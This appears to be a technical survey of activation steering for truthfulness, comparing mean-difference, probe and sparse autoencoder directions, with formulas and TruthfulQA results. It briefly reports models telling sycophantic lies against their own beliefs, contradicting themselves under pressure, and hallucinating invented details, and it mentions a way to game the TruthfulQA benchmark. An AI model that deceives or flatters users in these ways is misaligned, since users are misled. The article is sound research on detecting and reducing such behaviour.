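# Sparse autoencoder features and mean-difference directions for steering language models toward factual answers

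## Steering a language model toward true answers

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and the result reads fluently whether or not it is correct. Activation steering is one way to make false statements rarer. Researchers change the numbers that the model computes while it writes, without changing the trained model itself. The hard part is choosing the change. One family of methods compares the model's internal state on true and false examples and pushes it along the difference. Another picks an entry from a dictionary of internal patterns that a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned without labels. The dictionary entries seemed more precise, and there are now enough studies to examine whether they are.

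### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) describe this process as a stream in *Inference-Time Intervention*, and the running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

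An activation is also a point in a space with thousands of axes, and a property of the text may correspond to a direction in that space. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth direction. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and found that, in the larger models, activations for true statements separated clearly from activations for false ones. They also replaced the activation at the end of the Chicago sentence with the one from the same sentence about Toronto, and the model's answer moved toward "true". So these activations influence the output as well as correlating with truth.

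In the same work, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities at one layer of LLaMA-2-13B was roughly at right angles to the direction for the negated versions of those statements. A direction fitted to only one of those sets may have captured something other than truth, such as whether the two names belong together, which correlates with truth in the original statements and with falsehood in the negated ones.

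To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction vector to its activations as it generates text, and every later layer computes from the altered values. Steering doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so anyone with access to the model's internals can strengthen, weaken or remove the intervention.

To compute a mean-difference direction, researchers run the model on statements labelled true or false, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses hundreds of contrasting pairs, which reduces the noise from any single pair, and adds the resulting vector at every token after the prompt. A closely related alternative, the probe direction, consists of the weights of a simple classifier trained to tell the two groups apart. Marks and Tegmark found that the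 difference of averages classified statements about as well as other probes and had more effect on the model's output.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary, without anyone specifying which properties those entries should represent. Researchers then inspect the texts on which each entry, or feature, becomes active. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that is active on names the model does not recognise, such as "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men". A different feature is active on the real names, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". To steer with a feature, one raises its activation level, which amounts to adding the feature's direction to the residual stream. Both methods therefore steer by adding a vector, but they derive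 that vector differently.

### What "truthful" can mean

Papers use "truthfulness" for at least three goals, and a vector that serves one of them may do little for another.

The simplest goal is for the model's statements to match the world. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts a claim as true only if it describes "the literal truth about the real world", whatever the model or anyone else believes.

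A model's output is honest if it agrees with what the model itself represents as true, even if that is false. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) defines a lie as the assertion of something the model believes to be false, and defines the model's belief as what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who, out of paranoia, believes in a bribe that never happened and so makes a call that is honest but wrong.

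A model may also have no answer to a question. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third status for statements, neither true nor false, for cases where the model's training supports neither the statement nor its denial. A steering vector can also target whether the model has an answer. In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) build a mean-difference direction from questions that a model can and cannot answer. They read the activation at the last token of the question, before the model generates an answer, so the direction reflects a property of the question.

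In the trivia collection TriviaQA, the listed answer for Greenland's national animal is the polar bear. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered "polar bear" to an ordinary prompt and "Arctic fox" when the prompt told it to be truthful. If the model is about to write "Arctic fox", steering toward truth should produce "polar bear". Steering toward honesty should do the same here, since Llama has evidently learned the right answer. But a model that had learned the wrong animal in training would be honest in answering "Arctic fox", and a perfect honesty vector would not change its answer. Steering toward uncertainty should produce "I don't know", which removes a false statement but, in Llama's case, also loses a correct answer that the model could have given.

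In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise several sorts of truth, from empirical facts to facts within fiction. The probes carried over well from one sort to another, but they scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 (chance is 0.5) on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. When used for steering, directions specific to one domain raised the model's confidence in correct answers. The direction common to all domains slightly lowered it, so a direction that is good for detecting truth in general is apparently not the best one for steering a model toward true answers.

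Steering can also make a model more honest without making it more accurate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three steering methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of honest answers on the MASK benchmark from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. MASK checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, so an answer can count as honest even if it is false.

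### Errors with and without the knowledge

A steering vector does not contain a store of facts, so if it changes a model's answer from "Arctic fox" to the correct "polar bear", the model most likely had the right answer stored already. How often do models store the right answer but give a wrong one?

Li and colleagues reported a 40% gap in LLaMA-7B between the accuracy of a probe that judged answers from the model's activations and the accuracy of the answers the model wrote. That comparison favors the probe, which only has to judge a given answer and would be right half the time by guessing. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test. They measured how well a classifier on the activations ranked right answers above wrong ones, and compared this with ranking by the model's own output probabilities. The classifier did better by 40% on average, in relative terms,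 though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether a model's knowledge of a fact affects steering. They collected six answers to each question and counted the fact as known if all six were right and as unknown if none was. They then used altered prompts, some quite ordinary, to get wrong answers to questions whose answers the models knew. On TriviaQA, mean-difference steering corrected 13% to 21% of the wrong answers where the model knew the fact, and 5% to 7% where it did not. The pattern held in all three models they tested. Part of the difference may come from the test's design, since a model that has just been pushed away from a right answer could return to it after almost any disturbance. Still, Kim, Gal and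 colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found a similar difference with other methods. They called an error recoverable if some rewording, instruction or sampling setting produced the right answer. Seven methods based on uncertainty estimates corrected, on average, 29.5% of the recoverable errors they flagged and 3.9% of the rest.

Steering is difficult even in the favourable cases. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along a probe direction corrected no wrong answers at any of six strengths in seven models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Those experiments changed one layer at one token position, whereas Simhi and colleagues changed 48 attention heads (parts of layers that move information between tokens), so where the model is changed may matter as much as the direction used.

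Steering is most promising when a model knows the answer but gives a wrong one, and such cases are few, at least in trivia. Llama-3.1-8B answered 66% of the TriviaQA questions correctly in all six attempts and failed every time on 31%. Under realistic prompts, it gave wrong answers to about 5% of the questions it knew. Those errors affected a little over 3% of all questions and made up roughly a tenth of its errors. For most of the other errors, the realistic improvement without outside information is for the model to admit that it doesn't know.

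### How studies keep score

TruthfulQA, built by Lin and colleagues, is the usual benchmark for steering toward true answers. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, written so that some people would answer them falsely. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a model that imitates human text may well answer that you will have seven years of bad luck. Such questions suit steering because the model's training text usually contains the truth as well as the superstition.

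The multiple-choice form, MC1, pairs one true answer with several false ones. In the original procedure, researchers don't show the model the list. They compute the probability it assigns to each answer and give credit if the true one ranks highest. This takes little compute, but a model can get credit without writing the true answer on its own. Some steering studies use a finer measure. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the margin between the log-likelihood of the true answer and that of its strongest false rival, which can improve even when the ranking stays the same.

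Many evaluators later began to show models the whole list of answers, which created a loophole. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without seeing the question. False answers often paraphrase one another, so the answer that differs from the rest is likely to be true. The benchmark's makers responded with a two-option version, described in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*. Models scored about the same on both versions, so the older results are probably still valid.

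Graders judge the truth and informativeness of free-form answers separately, because "I have no comment" counts as true and a model that always gave that reply would have a perfect truth score. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to grade truth, and it agreed with human graders on 90% to 96% of answers from models whose answers it had not been trained on. More recent work, such as *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), uses graders built on Llama 2 and multiplies the rates of true and informative answers. Li and colleagues popularized steering toward true answers with an intervention that raised the score of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

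A combined score for truth and informativeness can rise even when truthfulness falls. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) cites a case where the share of answers both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1% while truthfulness alone fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, because the model gave informative answers much more often. The method in that case altered the choice of tokens instead of the activations, but a combined score can hide a drop in truthfulness with either approach. Huang also reports that Li and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 42.3%, but the model became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, rising from 2.16 to 2.41.

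Known-versus-unknown question sets measure the third goal. Ferrando and colleagues ask about players, films, cities and songs. They call an entity known if the model gets at least two facts about it right and unknown if it gets every fact wrong, and discard the cases in between. Yang and colleagues sample ten answers per question and call the question known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. Their hallucination rate is the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer, so it should be reported alongside how often the model refuses questions it could have answered. Papers also define "hallucination" differently. In Kim and colleagues' audit of papers from five major venues, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, so a reported reduction may mean more correct answers or only more refusals.

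### Why dictionary features looked promising

A mean-difference direction captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, including wording, topic and tone. SAE features seemed to avoid this problem because they are learned without labels, people can inspect what a feature responds to before using it, and each feature should represent something narrow, so changing it should have fewer side effects. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) expresses this expectation, presenting SAE steering as more interpretable than work on raw activations and as giving finer control.

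When Ferrando and colleagues increased the "unknown entity" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they increased the "known entity" feature, it gave invented details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player about whom it had previously declined to answer. Few demonstrations link an interpretable feature so directly to hallucination. But the researchers chose both features using labelled sets of known and unknown entities, so the method only partly avoided the need for labels. The vector they added was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, and increasing the "unknown entity" feature also made the model refuse a question about a famous player.

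None of this shows how a mean-difference direction from the same examples would have performed. Dictionary features would have an advantage if they reduced false statements more than mean-difference and probe directions do, or reduced them as much with less damage to the model's other abilities. A fair comparison requires the same model, the same target and comparable steering strength, since stronger steering can raise both the truth score and the damage.

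## How the two kinds of direction are built and applied

To build a mean-difference direction, researchers need examples that differ in truth and in as little else as possible. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* gets them from multiple-choice questions with two options. One question in its hallucination set asks whether the Marauder's Map, a magical object from the Harry Potter books, played a role in the United States entering World War I. The true option is that the map is fictional and played none, and the false option is that it influenced the decision. The researchers run the model on the question twice, once followed by the letter of the true option and once by the letter of the false one, and record the activation at that letter. With $N$ such pairs, the direction at a given layer is

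$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{true}}-h_i^{\text{false}}\right)=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$$

where $h$ is an activation and $\mu$ the average over a class. (The original vector points toward hallucination and the researchers subtract it, which comes to the same thing.) Only the last letter differs within a pair, so topic and wording cancel in the subtraction. The letter itself may not cancel. Activations also cluster by whether the letter is A or B, so if the true option were usually A, part of the direction would simply mean "A". The formula works without pairs too, but then the researchers have to rely on the two groups being similar on average.

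The choice of layer matters a good deal. The same researchers tried every layer of Llama 2 Chat and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Activations began to separate by behaviour, and not just by answer letter, about a third of the way through the network. When the researchers added the layer-13 vector at later layers, its effect fell steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the information.

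The choice of token also matters. Li and colleagues read the activation at the last token of a combined question and answer. Marks and Tegmark used the punctuation mark that ends a statement, where swapping activations between the Chicago and Toronto sentences had shifted the model's answer.

A direction also depends on the kind of untruth in the examples used to build it. In Ying and colleagues' steering test on 1,024 factual questions, most domain-specific directions helped. The general truth direction lowered the model's preference for correct answers, and the direction specific to sycophantic lies lowered it even more.

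### Probe directions and why they differ

The classifier behind a probe direction is usually logistic regression, which turns an activation into an estimated probability that the example is true:

$$P(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+c)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ to fit the labels. The vector $w$ is the probe direction. Moving an activation along $w$ raises the probe's estimate more than moving it the same distance in any other direction, so $w$ looks like a natural choice for steering.

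But a classifier's job is to separate two groups, and the best direction for that need not run from one group's centre to the other's. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, logistic regression arrives at

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much activations vary within a class and which of their components vary together. Unlike the mean difference, the probe corrects for this variation.

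Suppose an activation consisted of just two numbers, one for truth and one for formality, and true examples averaged 2 units higher than false ones on the first and 1 unit higher on the second. The mean-difference direction is then (2, 1). Within each class, let both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that examples with unusually high truth scores also tend to be unusually formal. The formula then gives a probe direction proportional to (2, −1). The probe subtracts formality, even though true examples are more formal on average, because this cancels some of the noise in the truth score. This makes the probe a better classifier but an odd steering vector, since it pushes activations toward truth and away from the formality that true examples have.

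The angle between the two directions in real models depends on the concept and the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, it was at least 0.98 in both Llama and Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. The paper attributes the gap to Qwen's honest and dishonest activations overlapping more, so that rotating away from the mean difference improves the classifier more.

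### Which direction changes the output more

Marks and Tegmark tested both kinds of direction on true/false judgements. They built them from statements about cities and other simple facts, then gave LLaMA-2 models statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. They added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement and measured the model's preference for TRUE, which is $D=P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$. The score is

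$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

A score of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. The experiment also included the reverse test, subtracting the direction from true statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this experiment for its main measure of causal effect.

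With directions built from the city statements, the mean difference scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the reverse test, they scored 0.90 and 0.19. The mean difference scored higher in seven of eight conditions, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller, and with the city statements logistic regression scored higher in the reverse test (0.99 versus 0.89).

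Some of the 13B gap may be due to differences in the vectors' lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe the vector came from. This scaling keeps the mean difference at full length but gives any other direction only the length of the mean difference's projection onto it, which is always shorter. In the two-number example, the probe vector would be (1.2, −0.6), which is 60% as long as (2, 1).

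It's also unclear how much of the effect was about truth. Marks and Tegmark built another mean-difference direction from text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. In the 13B model, that direction scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the Spanish statements, although the probe trained on the same text was bad at recognising truth on several other datasets. Because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in the Spanish set (r = 0.95), steering toward plausible text can be mistaken there for steering toward truth.

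Li and colleagues compared mean-difference, probe and random directions on written answers, tuning the strength separately for each. The mean difference raised LLaMA-7B's combined TruthfulQA score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe direction reached only 34.8% and the random direction 31.2%. The mean difference also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text far more than the probe direction did, with a KL divergence (defined below) of 0.27 against 0.06.

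*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* removes this difference by comparing directions that disturb neutral text equally. It also tests the directions in between, with a formula that blends the two:

$$w_\lambda\propto\left(\Sigma+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\left(\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the result behaves like a probe, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the mean difference. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But the mean difference steered better on TruthfulQA, where the best probe moved the margin between the true answer and its strongest false rival only 21% to 64% as much. No blend beat the mean difference by the 10% required in advance.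 The steering gap isn't general, however, since the best probe steered sentiment about as well as the mean difference did.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* also provides contrary evidence on truth. Across 48 combinations of model and dataset, the mean difference had the weakest effect on output of all the probes tested. Its effects were consistently small, while those of the two strongest probes, both more elaborate than logistic regression, varied a lot across settings.

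On balance, the mean difference seems a better default than a probe direction for steering toward truth, so dictionary features should have to outperform it. A feature that outperforms only a probe direction may have been compared with the weaker baseline.

### The two original recipes

Li and colleagues called their method inference-time intervention (ITI). It changes the outputs of attention heads before they reach the residual stream. They paired the TruthfulQA questions with their listed true and false answers, which gave 5,918 examples, recorded each head's output at the last token, and trained a separate probe for every head. Many heads did no better than chance. The best was right on 83.3% of held-out examples. They kept the top $K$ heads, 48 in the main setting, and shifted each one along its own mean-difference direction:

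$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\sum_{h}Q_l^h\left(a_l^h+\alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\right)$$

In this formula, $x_l$ is the residual stream vector at layer $l$, $a_l^h$ is the output of head $h$, and the matrix $Q_l^h$ maps that output into the residual stream. The unit vector $\theta_l^h$ is the direction, $\sigma_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ is the coefficient the researcher sets. For heads outside the top $K$, $\theta_l^h$ is zero. So ITI uses probes to choose which heads to steer and mean differences to set the direction. The shift is the same at every token, so researchers can also add it permanently to the model's bias terms, which adds no computation when the model runs.

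Li and colleagues took their directions from some TruthfulQA questions and tested them on others, so the directions may have picked up the style of the benchmark. To check this, they tried the same directions on other datasets. LLaMA-7B's accuracy at ranking a true answer above a plausible false one rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. These gains are much smaller than those on TruthfulQA. As the coefficient increased, the model answered "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score rose and then fell.

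Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is simpler because it steers the residual stream at one layer with a single mean-difference vector. In Llama 2 13B Chat, subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average probability of the hallucinated option from 54% to 42%. Adding it had a larger effect, raising the probability to 78%. In free-form answers from the 7B model, subtraction lowered GPT-4's hallucination rating from 3.28 to 2.60 on a ten-point scale. One test question was based on the false premise that Mexican tacos are made with pages from old books. The model described the filling of these "book tacos" when the vector was added, but corrected the premise when it was subtracted.

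In CAA's original test on TruthfulQA, the researchers subtracted a *sycophancy* vector, not the hallucination vector, and the 13B model's average probability for the true answer rose from 0.60 to 0.62. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average probability of the right answer on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, from 0.63 to 0.57.

### Current scores on TruthfulQA

Both methods are now standard baselines. Wang, Li and colleagues (*IDEEA*, 2026) ran them on six instruction-tuned models and tuned the settings for each on questions outside the test set. The table gives the combined score for truth and informativeness, in percent.

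| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 74.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 |

Scores varied by roughly two to seven points between test splits, so several of these differences are too small to mean much. The large ones come mostly from changes in how often the answers were informative. CAA made Llama 2 7B slightly less truthful but raised its share of informative answers from 63% to 83%. ITI made the same model slightly more truthful but less informative, and its combined score fell. Wang and colleagues' own method, which picks one of several directions for each input, achieved a larger average gain than either, so steering with labelled examples can do better than one fixed mean difference.

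Other tests of ITI on recent models are less favourable. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that ITI lowered multiple-choice accuracy (MC1) from 38.6% to 36.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 40.2% to 24.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, a design in newer models where several heads share part of their computation. When they kept the mean-difference vectors but chose the heads by another method and weighted them by relevance, accuracy on the Qwen model rose to 44.4%, so the problem was apparently where ITI applied the vectors rather than the vectors themselves.

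The steering settings matter about as much as where the steering is applied. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhan and colleagues measured a score of 28.5% without steering, 35.2% with ITI at a coefficient of 10, and 21.9% at a coefficient of 30. Steering all 1,024 heads lowered the score to 17.8%.

Even the unsteered scores differ between papers. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Gemma-2-2B scored 48.6% unsteered and 47.5% with ITI, whereas Wang and colleagues measured a rise from 27.9% to 46.3% on a model of the same family and size. Differences in prompts, graders and model versions can easily shift a baseline by this much, so gains from different papers are hard to compare. Comparisons between dictionary features and mean differences are useful mainly when the same team tested both.

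### Inside a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of feature activation levels, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximate activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the version trained for Google's Gemma 2 models. With the activation written as a column vector $h$, it computes

$$z=\phi\left(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat h=Wz+b$$

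The list $z$ has one entry per feature and is much longer than $h$. For example, *SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses dictionaries with about 16,000 entries for the Gemma models and 32,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. The function $\phi$ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. Each column of the decoder matrix $W$ is the decoder direction $d_f$ of one feature $f$. The rebuilt activation $\hat h$ is a constant $b$ plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation level.

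Training minimises

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of active features. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features. (The $\lambda$ here sets the balance between them and has nothing to do with the one above.) He and colleagues describe a common variant that penalises the sum of the activation levels instead of their number. Nothing in either loss refers to truth. A feature for truth will appear only if it helps to rebuild activations cheaply.

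The SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. The reconstruction error is whatever remains:

$$e=h-\hat h$$

Each feature has two directions. Its encoder weights determine when it becomes active, much as a probe's weights do, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the decoder direction is the better guide to what a feature represents, because the encoder weights also adjust for interference from other signals. Researchers steer with the decoder for this reason, which also explains why a probe direction can differ from a mean difference.

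### Choosing a feature

The simplest way to choose among thousands of features is to search their text labels. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists features with descriptions, many of them written by language models. Wang and colleagues used it to find truth-related features for their SAE baseline. These labels usually describe the text on which a feature is active, so a feature that is active on discussions of honesty would match a search for "truth" but might do nothing to make an answer correct.

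Alternatively, researchers can compare how active each feature is on two sets of prompts. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scores each feature by the contrast

$$C(f)=\text{share of task prompts with } f \text{ active}-\text{share of neutral prompts with } f \text{ active}$$

and keeps the top 300. This finds features that have something to do with the task, including features for its topic or format.

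A stricter method uses labelled answers to measure how well each feature separates true from false ones. For this, He and colleagues use the F-statistic, the variance between the class averages divided by the variance within the classes. It is higher for a feature whose activation differs reliably between the classes than for one with a large but erratic difference. Jørgensen and Hansen, who were looking for topics such as baseball, use a version of the F1 score, which is high only if a feature is active on most examples of the topic and on few others.

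None of these scores measures what happens when someone changes the feature, so some researchers also test the effect on output. *Look Before You Steer* clamps each of its 300 candidates and adds up the changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

$$\delta(f)=\sum_t\left|p_{\text{steered}}(t)-p_{\text{base}}(t)\right|$$

It discards features for which the average is below 0.01. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, uses a more direct test. The researchers ranked features by the difference in their activation, steered with each of the top 1,000, and kept the 40 that most strongly produced the behaviour they were studying. The equivalent for truthfulness would be to steer with every candidate and grade the answers, which takes more computation but directly measures the effect on truthfulness.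 Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor feature selection explains much of SAE steering's bad reputation.

Apart from the search by text label, all of these methods need contrasting examples or a graded outcome.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

Having chosen feature $f$, one can add its decoder direction to every activation:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,d_f$$

As with a mean difference, every token gets the same push, whether or not the feature was already active.

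Clamping sets the feature's activation level to a fixed value $c$, leaves the other features as they were, and decodes the result. Jørgensen and Hansen add the reconstruction error back afterwards, so that the model doesn't lose the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. Everything except feature $f$ then cancels, and the new activation is

$$h'=\hat h+(c-z_f)\,d_f+e=h+(c-z_f)\,d_f$$

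where $z_f$ is the feature's original level. If $c$ is 10, a token on which the feature was inactive gets a push of 10, a token where it stood at 7 gets a push of 3, and a token where it stood at 12 gets a push of 2 in the opposite direction. So clamping is also vector addition, with a coefficient that varies from token to token.

Without the error, the formula has an extra term, $-e$, so the model receives an altered activation even if the feature's level hasn't changed. The procedure published by He and colleagues omits the error. It shifts the feature levels, decodes them and puts the decoded vector back into the model. A drop in quality under such a procedure may come from the missing error rather than the chosen features.

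Ablation is clamping to zero:

$$h'=h-z_f\,d_f$$

Ablating a feature changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive, so it is the gentlest of the three interventions. But it can only remove the feature's contribution. Ablating a feature linked to deception might make a model more truthful, while ablating a truth feature is useful mainly for testing whether the model relies on it.

### What dictionary steering leaves out

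Since the error is defined as the remainder, every activation satisfies

$$h=Wz+b+e$$

exactly, however good or bad the SAE is. Now average this equation over the true examples, average it over the false ones, and subtract. The constant $b$ cancels. Writing $\Delta$ for a difference between the two averages,

$$\Delta h=W\Delta z+\Delta e=\sum_f \Delta z_f\,d_f+\Delta e$$

The left side is the mean-difference direction. The right side is the same vector written as a sum over all the features in the dictionary, plus a remainder. Each feature's weight, $\Delta z_f$, is its average activation on true examples minus its average activation on false ones.

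If a researcher keeps only a set $S$ of features, the steering vector becomes

$$v_S=\sum_{f\in S}\Delta z_f\,d_f$$

This vector differs from the mean difference only in omitting the other features and the average error. He et al. start from almost exactly this construction. They take the difference between class averages in feature space, keep a small number of features from a shortlist of 128, and then adjust the weights by further training. Steering with one feature keeps a single term of the sum and lets the researcher set its size.

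One has to encode the examples first and then average the encodings. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) shows that feeding a mean difference to the encoder gives misleading results, because the difference is a much shorter vector than a real activation and lacks the components that all activations share.

So dictionary steering works better than mean-difference steering when the discarded part is mostly confound, and worse when it contains much of the truth signal. In the earlier example with two numbers, truth and formality, the mean difference is (2, 1), so steering with it makes the model more truthful and, as a side effect, more formal.

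Suppose an SAE's dictionary has one feature for truth, with decoder direction (1, 0), and one for formality, with direction (0, 1). The SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly, and the mean difference is 2 units of the truth feature plus 1 unit of the formality feature. Keeping only the truth feature gives (2, 0), which removes the formality confound and preserves the whole truth component, as advocates of SAE steering hope.

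Now suppose the dictionary has only the formality feature. Each activation's truth value ends up in the reconstruction error, so $W\Delta z$ is (0, 1) and $\Delta e$ is (2, 0). Dictionary steering can only produce (0, 1), which is the confound. The mean difference is still (2, 1), because it doesn't depend on the dictionary. A researcher who chose features by contrasting true and false examples would pick the formality feature, since it is more active on the true ones. A good text label would reveal the mistake, but the dictionary has no other feature to steer with.

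If truth and formality usually occurred together in the SAE's training text, the dictionary might also contain one blended feature that points along (2, 1). Steering with that feature would match steering with the mean difference, including the confound with formality.

Real dictionaries have thousands of features, and the truth signal may be spread over many of them. He et al. compared average activations on positive and negative examples and found that a few features showed strong contrasts for sentiment, while the differences for truthfulness were more spread out. Keeping only one or a few features should therefore discard more of the signal for truth than for sentiment. Jørgensen and Hansen also caution that a dictionary may not include everything a model represents.

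To find out which case they are in, researchers can compute $\Delta e$ before steering and see how much of the mean difference the dictionary misses. They can also steer with the full sum $W\Delta z$, which drops the error and keeps every feature. If the full sum works as well as the mean difference and a single feature doesn't, the loss comes from selecting only one feature. If the full sum does worse than the mean difference, the error contained part of what made the mean difference work.

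The comparison between the two kinds of direction is exact only if the kept features retain their average weights, $\Delta z_f$. A feature chosen by its label may have a $\Delta z_f$ near zero, and giving it a large coefficient then steers the model in a direction that the labelled examples don't support. Clamping a feature to a fixed value makes the comparison even less exact, because the size of the resulting change varies from token to token.

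### Three measures of steering strength

The coefficient is the number that multiplies the vector, or the level at which a researcher clamps a feature. Papers nearly always report it, but it's almost useless for comparing methods. Li and colleagues used a coefficient of 15, measured in standard deviations, in each of 48 heads. Wang and colleagues tried coefficients of 1 to 3 for SAE features and got gibberish above that. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features at levels from 100 to 575.

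The same coefficient can have different effects even within one model, because residual stream vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer. *Look Before You Steer* used the same range of coefficients, up to 20, at different depths of a 9-billion-parameter model. By the end of that range, 2.7% of the features at layer 20 had not responded, compared with 46% at layer 36.

The norm is the length of the vector that one actually adds. It means most as a fraction of the length of the activation:

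$$r=\frac{\lVert h'-h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) scales its truth direction to 5% of the average activation length, then multiplies it by a number from −5 to 5, so the largest push is about a quarter of the length of a typical activation. Qwen2-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes, compared with −0.8 points for a random direction. Both directions had the same length, so the comparison is a fair test of whether the direction matters.

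Two pushes of equal length can still disturb the model by different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Length is also a poor guide across models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used a standard push of 10% of the activation's length for Llama and Qwen but only 1% for Gemma, whose activations at the chosen layer are far longer.

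The third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, looks at the output. For each text $x$ in a set $X$, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token without steering, $p_0$, and with steering, $p_s$:

$$K=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_t p_0(t\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_0(t\mid x)}{p_s(t\mid x)}$$

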